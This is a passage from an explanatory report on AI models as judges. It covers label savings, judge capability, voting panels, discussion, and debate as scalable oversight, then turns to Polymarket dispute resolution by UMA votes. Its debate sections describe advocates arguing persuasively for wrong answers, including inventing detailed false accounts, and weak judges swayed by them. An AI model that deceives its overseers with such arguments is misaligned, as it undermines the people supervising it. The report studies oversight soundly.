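| Rejects 10 correct answers | 556 |
| Rejects 5 correct answers, accepts 5 incorrect ones | 802 |
| Accepts 10 incorrect answers | 1,000 |
| Rejects 2 correct answers | 185 |

The judge in the third row accepts everything, so it saves no work at all.

Without human labels, a judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own can rank better models lower. Suppose several models answer true-or-false questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks these extra correct answers wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that it would therefore rank the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

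In the experiments, the savings were often smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the savings factor exceeded 2 only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings slightly, but the factor stayed below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample of the answers, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the method has no systematic error. It therefore does not cover methods that accept a small bias, such as the one by Shen and colleagues. The condition on accuracy may also fail, because a judge with web search, a reference answer or an easy checking task may well agree with people more often than the model answers correctly. When it does, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by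 more than half. Writing references takes human work, but one set can be reused for every model tested later.

The result also doesn't show whether to accept a single verdict. Alice and Bob want to know who is right about one game, so they need the judge's error rates on questions like theirs, not the number of labels saved in a large survey.

### Judges trained for the job

Developers often train a small model specifically to judge, because this costs less than using a large general one. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how well such judges keep up as models improve. They trained three models in three ways each, producing nine judges for competition mathematics. Each training example paired a correct response with an incorrect one, both from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. They then tested the judges on pairs from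 stronger models that solved 42% to 50%.

All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, which may explain part of this drop. But training the judges on the stronger responses instead improved their accuracy on those responses in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training examples caused at least part of the drop. The retrained judges were nearly as accurate on the older responses as before, and a few were more accurate.

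Every judge also did worse on questions that had not appeared in its training. This is a more serious problem for settling disputes, where the question is usually new. The experiments used models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, so they do not show whether a much larger model's performance would drop as much.

### Is there a minimum?

Some models are too weak to judge even simple cases. Krumdick and colleagues could not use Gemma 2 2B as a judge because it did not reliably return a verdict in the required form. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-1.7B picked the better response in 46.3% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Small judges can be inaccurate even when they are given a reference answer. In the solar-cell test, one of the small open models had a κ of only 0.621 when given the reference, and it judged 32.5% of answers correct when only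 20.4% were.

A judge needs some minimum level of capability, but that minimum is a poor guide for choosing one. A model's size does not reliably show whether it meets the minimum, since *Agent Planning Benchmark* found that one open model with 235 billion parameters performed much worse than another open model from the same developer. Ability also varies by subject. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.592 on factual knowledge and 0.026 on mathematics.

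When the judge has no reference answer, there is better evidence that how capable it must be depends on the model it is judging. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models often contain contradictions, while those from strong models tend to follow coherently from one early mistake. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts all of its correct answers but rejects only 17% of its wrong ones. Then 83% of the accepted answers are correct, only three percentage points more than without the judge.

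*BenGER* (2026) found a similar pattern in German law. GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human grader when the solutions were written by people, but failed it when they were written by language models. This result is tentative because there were few human graders.

A judge does not have to be better than the model it judges if it has enough help. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), human markers found that GPT-5.6 Sol had fully answered only 36.75% of a set of obscure questions. When it judged those answers, it agreed with the markers 92.6% of the time, presumably because it had a list of what each answer should contain.

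It is therefore most useful to set the judge's minimum capability according to the question and the help available, such as a document, a reference answer or a debate in which two models argue opposite sides. A small model may be able to compare two dates, but Claude Opus 5.5 could not check a statistic when it had no access to the underlying data.

The parties to a dispute can test whether a judge is capable enough before they rely on it. They can collect questions similar to the disputed one with known answers, add wrong answers that an informed opponent might believe, and give the judge the same help it will have in the real case. The wrong answers need to be convincing, since a judge that rejects 1731 as the opening date of the Kelmouth Bridge may still accept 1931.

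The museum and the historical society should also ask the judge an open question before showing it either party's answer. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Nano, a very small model, declined to answer most of the questions about less familiar facts, but it gave a verdict when it had to check a proposed answer. If the judge cannot say when the Kelmouth Bridge opened, the two parties should find a document for it before asking it to choose between their dates.

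## Using several judges, and hearing both sides

When one judge is not accurate enough, one remedy is to ask several and take the majority verdict. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each judge has the same probability p of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as more judges are added, but if p is below one half, it falls.

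For three judges, the probability that the majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is the same formula as for a majority of repeated runs, with three votes instead of five. If each judge is right 82% of the time, the majority is right about 91% of the time. A majority of nine such judges would be right almost 99% of the time.

Repeated runs of one judge tend to repeat the same mistakes, but models from different companies seem more likely to make different ones. Their errors may still not be independent, as the theorem requires, because some questions are harder than others for every model. Suppose three judges are each always right on half the questions and right 64% of the time on the other half, where their errors are independent. Each judge is right on 82% of all questions, but the majority is right on only 85%.

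### Three models on 1,189 settled bets

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested panels of judges on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. The questions came from markets that closed in May 2025 or later. Kota treated Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers, and 59% of them were "no".

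For each question, a search engine supplied up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. Three models received the same sources, and each returned a yes-or-no verdict, its confidence and its reasoning. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model listed as GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results tables. All were small or old by late 2026, so a panel of current models might well score higher.

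DeepSeek was the best single judge, with 82.42% accuracy, and the other two scored 82.34% and 81.24%. A majority vote scored 82.93%. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised this to 83.43%, which is 12 more correct answers than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls the improvement over DeepSeek significant but reports no test of it. The published figures imply that the plain majority overruled DeepSeek on 44 questions and was right on 25 of them, a split that could easily be luck.

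The gain was so small because the models made many of the same mistakes. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same questions. For these three pairs of judges, it was 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. The table compares the number of questions expected if errors were independent to the number implied by Kota's results.

| Judges that were wrong | Expected if independent | Actual |
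|---|---|---|
| None | 656 | 864 |
| One | 432 | 122 |
| Two | 95 | 89 |
| All three | 7 | 114 |

A majority vote among three judges can correct a mistake only when one judge makes it alone. Exactly one judge was wrong on 122 questions instead of 432, and all three were wrong on 114 instead of 7.

One of those 114 questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in season 51. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three judges answered "no". Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 in a period that ended on January 1, 2026. It did, but all the sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three judges again answered "no". In both cases the judges treated a lack of evidence as a sign that the event had not happened.

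Kota suggests that overlapping training data may explain why DeepSeek and Llama had the most similar errors. But the judges' shared sources must also have caused some of the similarity. Judges that searched separately might have made fewer of the same mistakes, though the experiment cannot show how many fewer.

Accuracy varied much more between subjects than between methods. The table gives percentages for the larger categories and two smaller ones. The best single model was chosen separately for each category, after the results were known.

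| Category | Questions | Best single model | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Sports | 269 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Elections | 80 | 95.0 | 91.3 |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Politics | 311 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Crypto | 59 | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| Companies | 50 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Sports results are widely reported and rarely ambiguous. Checking whether a cryptocurrency reached a certain price by a certain date requires a price record, which a general web search may not find. In politics, the largest category, the weighted vote got about ten more questions right than the best single model. In elections it did worse, partly because the majority sometimes overruled a judge that was right.

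### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kota's three judges had an average correlation of 0.60, so they count as about 1.4 votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even a very large panel with that correlation would count as fewer than 1.7 votes. The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

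Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to checking a claim against a document. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and simulated accuracy.

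These correlations may overstate the problem for plain facts. The ground truth was the most common answer among 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. If all nine judges chose a reasonable minority reading, that counted as nine errors. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where the task was to pick the preferred answer.

The best single judge scored 71.8% on the sentence pairs, almost the same as the panel. On two similar sets, the best judge clearly beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. However, Kohli could identify the best judge only after scoring all nine, and the best judge was not always the same model. The average judge scored 67.5% on the sentence pairs, 4.5 points below the panel. A panel is a reasonable choice for people who cannot tell which judge is best. People who have similar questions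 with known answers may do better to test the judges on those and use only the best one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found the same pattern with more models. In this 2026 benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

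*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A panel of stronger models may therefore be more accurate mainly because each judge is better, and voting may add little.

### When the judges discuss the case

Kota also tested a panel whose members discussed each question. The three models first answered separately. Each then read the other two models' verdicts and reasoning, without their names, and could change its own answer, but was instructed to do so only if it had made a specific mistake or missed specific evidence. The majority answer after this step became the panel's verdict.

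The discussion panel was right on 76.11% of the questions, less than any of the three models alone, and got about 80 fewer questions right than the voting panel. Confident but wrong arguments did persuade some models to abandon correct answers, as Kota suggests, but this explains very little of the drop. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers.

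Most of the drop in accuracy came before the discussion. Undoing the changes made during discussion shows that each model's first answers were 75% to 76% accurate, compared with 81% to 82% in the voting experiment. The prompt was worded differently, which may have caused the gap, but Kota did not test this. The experiment therefore shows that discussion didn't help, but it doesn't show that discussion caused a large loss of accuracy.

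Discussion did little to settle disagreements correctly. The models initially disagreed on 187 questions. After discussion, they agreed on 58 of these, and 56.9% of the agreed answers were right. On the 129 questions that remained split, the majority was right 52.7% of the time. The discussion panel beat the weighted vote in two categories. One was companies, where it scored 68% against 58%, a difference of only five questions.

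There is better evidence that judges conform to the majority. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some to hold a true belief about a topic and others a false one. The judges read a debate about a related claim, gave a verdict and then discussed it.

In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their verdicts 25.1% of the time during the discussion, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. Requiring agreement also lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy was low even without this requirement because the researchers gave the judges false beliefs, so the changes are more informative than the accuracy itself.

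Discussion helped when the panel contained different models. Panels of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they mixed models and personas, but panels of identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the mixed panels, judges with a wrong minority view were more likely to change their minds than judges with a correct one. In panels of identical judges, those with a correct minority view were more likely to change their minds.

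How much discussion helps also depends on the type of question. Kota cites an earlier experiment in which discussion among three models raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. A model can check each step of a calculation and find the mistake, but it is much harder to show that another judge has misread an ambiguous news report, especially without the report that would settle the matter.

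### Two advocates before one judge

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a separate judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would let a judge pick the right answer without being able to find it alone.

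Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. The researchers assigned one debater the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The debaters argued simultaneously in each of three rounds, and could reply to each other's arguments from earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

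The researchers also tested a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time while the judge asked it questions. The table gives the judges' accuracy as a percentage.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A language model that read the story itself scored 92.5%, so debate was useful mainly as a substitute for reading the source.

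Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. When a single adviser argued persuasively for a wrong answer, nobody challenged it. In a debate, both sides became more persuasive, but the side with the right answer gained more.

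This result depended on verified quotations. Judges did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, and worse with the arguments alone. The arguments therefore helped the side that was wrong. When people judged a debate incorrectly, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

In the Kelmouth Bridge dispute, the museum's advocate might quote a 1930 newspaper report that the bridge would open in 1931. A program could verify the quotation, but the historical society's advocate could point out that it only describes a plan, and quote a 1934 report of the first crossing. The judge could check both points by reading the quotations. Without any documents, the museum's advocate could invent a detailed account of an opening ceremony in 1931, and a judge that knew nothing about the bridge could not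 disprove it.

### When the judge has the same information

Debate is less useful when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models served as judges. When only the debaters could read an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article worked better.

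The effect of debate on accuracy varied by judge on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate without debate, and so was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself.

Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks, but that adviser was easy to beat because it had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. The judge was about as likely to believe this adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

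The researchers also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge's faulty reasoning caused 11 of those errors, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the winning debater had used an interpretation that suited its answer. Hearing both sides does not help when the judge cannot follow a correct objection or when the question has two reasonable meanings.

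*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a judge can make use of an objection. One model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Neither the first model nor the critic had to defend an answer it believed to be wrong.

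Adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of the five model pairings, compared with hearing only the first model. The first of these gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no significant change. Where the critic helped, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points and false rejections stayed about the same.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one pairing where the critic did not help, the researchers reviewed some of the judge's correct verdicts. Without a critic, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of them. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and tended to summarise the two arguments instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and answers to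 programming problems and puzzles are easier to check than most historical claims.

Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the opening statements. One independent objection may therefore be enough, and it takes less computation than a long exchange.

### Which judges benefit from a debate

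Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Their starting accuracy was low because about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. A single adviser produced no improvement.

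The results for language models were less consistent. These are the percentages for judges that had not received instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

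Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is too broad because GPT-5.2 improved. But debate can hurt a judge that is already right most of the time, since most of the verdicts it could change are correct. A weak judge can also be persuaded by an argument for the wrong side, as Gemma's drop to about the level of guessing suggests.

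The false side may be especially persuasive when the judge knows little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false claims when the people they talked to were unsure of their answer. The models had less success arguing for a false claim when the person was already confident of the truth. If model judges behave similarly, debate without checkable evidence will be least reliable on obscure questions, where people might most want help.

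### Why discussion and debate can have opposite effects

In a discussion, the people or models making the arguments also vote, so when one judge persuades another, the panel loses an independent vote. In the extreme case, three judges that are each right 82% of the time all adopt the first judge's answer, and the panel is still right only 82% of the time. The advocates in a debate do not vote, so they can be as biased as they like as long as the judge can check what they say.

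Discussion among judges favours whichever view starts with more supporters. In a panel of three, a judge that is right may change its answer simply because it is outnumbered. Debate instead assigns one advocate to each answer, even if every judge would initially have chosen the same one.

Debate could matter for the 114 questions that all three of Kota's judges got wrong, because somebody would have had to argue for the right answer. In a discussion, nobody would have started by arguing for it. But in a debate somebody would also have to argue against the right answer on the 864 questions that all three judges got right. If debate reversed 5% of those correct verdicts, it would lose about 43 questions and would have to correct 38% of the 114 wrong verdicts to break even.

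Judges can also vote after a debate without discussing it. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among people who had judged the debates separately, accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. Some of these people discussed the debate in small groups after giving their own verdicts, but their individual accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. For panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, voting was 50.5% accurate before a debate and 53.8% accurate after it, a difference that could be chance.

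## What changes when the question is disputed

Most tests of judges use undisputed questions. Disputed questions are so rare by comparison that a judge's overall accuracy is almost no guide to how it handles them. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet with cryptocurrency, 0.21% of markets went to a vote over their outcome in the year to May 2026, according to a company statement quoted by Devor (2026) in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*. A judge that got all of those markets wrong and the rest right would be 99.79% accurate.

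Losing sides are also more likely to dispute a judge's wrong verdicts than its right ones. Suppose a judge is right 98% of the time, and the losing side challenges 90% of its wrong verdicts but only 1% of its right ones. Out of 10,000 verdicts, the losers challenge 180 wrong ones and 98 right ones. About 65% of the challenged verdicts are therefore wrong, even though only 2% of all the judge's verdicts are.

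Language models tend to do best on sports questions. Kota cites a test in which a model was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% to 85% of those about politics and cryptocurrency. Yet sports was the largest category, at 31.5%, among the disputed events that Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* Polymarket may simply offer more bets on sports, but matches with disputed results are not typical, so a model's accuracy on sports questions in general may not carry over to them.

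Some disputes are easy to settle. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the observed challenges on Polymarket concerned outcomes proposed before the time set for settling the market. Waiting is often enough to resolve these, without a better judge.

Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of them disputed, and asked the models to identify the disputed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 57.0%, and GPT-4o the least, at 40.0%. Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the rules is not decisive in whether an event is disputed.

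GPT-4o's score of 40% casts some doubt on this. Guessing would give 50%, and over 1,098 events the gap is far too large to be bad luck. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 46% of the undisputed events and only 26% of the disputed ones. Reversing all its answers would have given 60% accuracy, better than any of the four models. The rules and dates the models saw must therefore contain some information about coming disputes, even if that information is only the subject of the bet.

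### Disputes of fact and disputes of meaning

In 2025, Polymarket users traded more than $200 million on whether President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine would appear in public in a suit between May 22 and June 30. During that period he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several news outlets, including the BBC, called this a suit. Others objected that the jacket and trousers did not match, or that he wore no tie. Users proposed both "Yes" and "No" as the outcome, other users challenged both, and a vote settled the question as "No", which infuriated many who had bet on "Yes".

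A dispute of fact is about what happened, and new evidence can settle it. In a dispute of interpretation, the two sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether it fits a term. Only a definition, or a person with the authority to supply one, can settle that. The argument over whether Zelenskyy wore a suit was a dispute of interpretation. More photographs would not have ended it, because the existing ones already showed what he was wearing and the two sides disagreed about whether those clothes counted as a suit.

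Other large disputes have turned on a term or a rule in the same way.

| Question | What was known | What people disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Would the company Strategy sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026? | It sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and 31 and disclosed this on June 1 | Whether a sale disclosed in June counts |
| Would there be a permanent peace deal with Iran? | The parties had an interim agreement | Whether it was "permanent" |
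| Would Donald Trump talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026? | Trump said they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it | Whether they had spoken, and what counts as proof |
| Who would win Venezuela's presidential election? | The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, and observers alleged fraud | Who had won, and whether official results or credible reporting should decide |

The bitcoin question is the purest example of a dispute about the rules rather than the facts. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) notes that two versions of the same bet, with deadlines in June and December, had already settled as "Yes" without dispute. The May version was disputed only over whether the disclosure also had to come before the deadline. Polymarket told voters that later confirmation did not count. The Iran bet, described in Dina's *Polymarket's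 $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026), depended on a single adjective. The question about Trump and Xi involves both kinds of dispute, because a recording of a phone call would have settled what happened but not what the rules accept as proof.

A question of fact has a ground truth even if nobody can find it. The suit question may have none, because the word "suit" clearly covers some outfits, clearly excludes others and leaves a few in between. If the contract does not define the word, researchers have no label to score the verdict against, so the judge's validity on this question is undefined, though they can still measure its reliability. A judge that returns "suit" in all of 1,000 runs is reliable, but people who read the word differently have not made a mistake.

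Researchers could replace the question with one that has an answer, such as how most people would have understood "suit" when they placed their bets. If a survey found that 70% of readers would call the outfit a suit, a judge that answered "suit" would agree with most readers. That may be a good reason to adopt its verdict, but it is a weaker result than being correct. Some of this uncertainty also affects ordinary news claims. Arya and colleagues found that their checker agreed best with professional fact-checkers when those fact-checkers were unanimous.

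Suppose the first traffic crossed the Kelmouth Bridge in 1934, but the mayor held the official ceremony in 1935. The museum and the historical society could accept both dates and still disagree about when the bridge opened. A judge that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" has to choose a meaning of "opened" without showing that it has done so. With a third label, such as "depends on the definition", the two parties would know to stop looking for documents and agree on what they are asking.

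Contracts sometimes avoid disputes over interpretation by naming a source, but the source can then differ from the facts. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes a bet on when a US government shutdown would end, with rules that relied on the website of the government's personnel office. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website changed on November 13, so people who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A judge asked when the shutdown ended would have correctly answered November 12 and so settled the contract wrongly. In another bet, about territory in Ukraine, someone allegedly edited the online map that the rules relied on.

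### How Polymarket's disputes go to a vote

On its international platform, Polymarket leaves disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period (two hours to two days, according to Kota), it becomes final. After a challenge, someone can make a new proposal, and a second challenge sends the question to a vote.

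The voters commit UMA tokens and get one vote per token. Voting lasts two to four days. During that time, the voters argue on the chat service Discord, and betting on the question continues. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their tokens to the winners. Devor counted 354 such votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

These penalties reward agreement with the majority. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compares the system to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by guessing which face the other entrants will choose. When the truth is plain, voters can expect each other to choose it, so the vote should usually be right. But when the question is whether a jacket and trousers make a suit, there is no obvious answer, and each voter has to predict how the others will vote. Another *SoK* paper, a 2025 survey of decentralised prediction markets, adds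 that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders have already backed the wrong outcome. At the time of the survey, the five largest holders controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the largest thirteen controlled more than the 65% needed to win.

The vote on whether Trump and Xi had spoken shows that evidence can play little part in a dispute. On March 29, the market's estimate of the probability that they had spoken rose as high as 96.5%, without fresh news of a call, after a voter with about a tenth of the votes announced a "Yes" on Discord. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the bet settled as "No".

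Many voters also have money on the result. Devor, a reporter for the American financial magazine *Barron's*, reviewed a random sample of 50 votes. In 36 of them (72%), some voters had active bets on the question they were deciding, and all of these voters chose the side they had bet on. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts but found a voter with a direct stake in only about 20% of disputes. The gap between the two rates is too large for chance, even with a sample of 50, so the two publications probably covered different periods or defined a stake differently.

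A person who honestly believes the answer is "Yes" would both bet and vote that way, so a vote that matches a bet does not prove bad faith. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. One voter who regularly voted on their own bets told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The losing side still has good grounds to distrust a verdict from voters who stood to gain from it, even if those voters were honest.

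Some outcomes have looked plainly wrong. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading covered whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed, yet someone proposed "Yes", others challenged it, and the vote made it final. After another vote, Polymarket refunded its users because it believed the voters had got the answer wrong. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges the whole process is open to manipulation. Liu and colleagues say the underlying problem is that the vote is final. The winning side defines the official outcome, so the system has no independent way to detect an error.

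### Five models and 259 disputed markets

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models would reach the same outcomes. They used the 259 markets that Polymarket's records in October 2025 showed as disputed and since settled. Five models with web search received each market's rules and had to give the right outcome, using only information from before the final decision. Each model judged every market three times, and its majority answer counted.

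| Judge | Agreed with the final outcome | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three are too close to rank because the margin of error on 259 markets is nearly 4 points. Of the two versions of GPT-4o, the more consistent judge agreed less often with the outcome, which is a familiar pattern.

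Wen and colleagues present the agreement as evidence that models can approximate UMA's decisions and could assist the voters without replacing them. The 89.6% calls for caution because it measures agreement with UMA, which can be wrong. On the mineral deal, a judge that correctly answered "No" would have been marked wrong. DeepSeek disagreed with the final outcome in 27 markets, but Wen and colleagues do not report how often it was right in those.

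Many of the 259 markets may never have reached a vote. Wen and colleagues required only one dispute, and the typical history they print is a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a settlement. Under the rules Devor describes, such a market settles without a vote. If most of these disputes were about premature proposals, like most of the challenges Liu and colleagues studied, the models often only had to read a result that had since become clear. If 60% of the markets were this easy and DeepSeek got 99% of them right, its agreement on the harder 40% would have been about 75%.

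The paper also gives no chance-corrected figure, and it does not report how many markets ended in "No". With two possible outcomes, a judge that answers "No" at the same rate as the official outcomes would have these values of κ at 89.6% agreement:

| Share of markets that ended in "No" | κ | Agreement from always answering "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.79 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% |

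In the last row, a judge that always gave the more common answer would have beaten all five models. The true share is probably much less extreme (59% of Kota's questions ended in "No"), but Wen and colleagues' statement that even the weakest model exceeded chance by a wide margin depends on this share, which they do not report. They also do not compare the models with the simplest alternative, picking whichever outcome the betting favoured at the time.

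The models' possible access to later information is the hardest problem to rule out. Every market in the test had already settled, and some, such as the suit market, had been in the news. Wen and colleagues told the models to search only for earlier information, but they report no filter to block later pages. Kota filtered the sources by publication date. A model that finds the official outcome in a search result can't easily ignore it. If a judge found the outcome online for 30% of the markets and was right on 85% of the others, it would score 89.5%, almost exactly DeepSeek's result.

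Repeating the test on markets with open disputes would remove this doubt. The researchers would record each of the model's verdicts before the vote ended, then compare it with the outcome. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputes in the first months of 2026, so collecting several hundred would not take long.

### Choosing the judge before the betting starts

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, proposes replacing the voters with a model that everyone can inspect in advance. He made the proposal in the a16z crypto article, whose publisher is part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and invests in blockchain companies. Whoever creates a bet would name the exact version of the model, the full prompt and the sources the model may consult. A blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter, would store these choices before anyone could trade. After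 the event, the named model would run with the stored prompt, and its verdict would decide who got paid.

Using a model with a prompt fixed before trading starts has advantages over a vote. The model has no bets of its own, and nobody can bribe it. People who dislike the prompt can decline to trade, and no one can change it halfway through. By contrast, the Polymarket users who bet on whether Trump would talk to Xi did not learn how the company interpreted the rules until the end of the month.

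The proposal also offers a way to settle disputes of interpretation, by replacing the question. "Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?" becomes "Will this model, with this prompt, call it a suit?", which has a definite answer once the model has run. Before betting, traders could show the model pictures of borderline outfits and publish its answers. A written definition might achieve the same with less effort, and Kalshi told Devor that it tries to avoid disputes by wording its contracts carefully. But nobody can foresee every outfit, and a model can apply a definition to cases its writers never considered.

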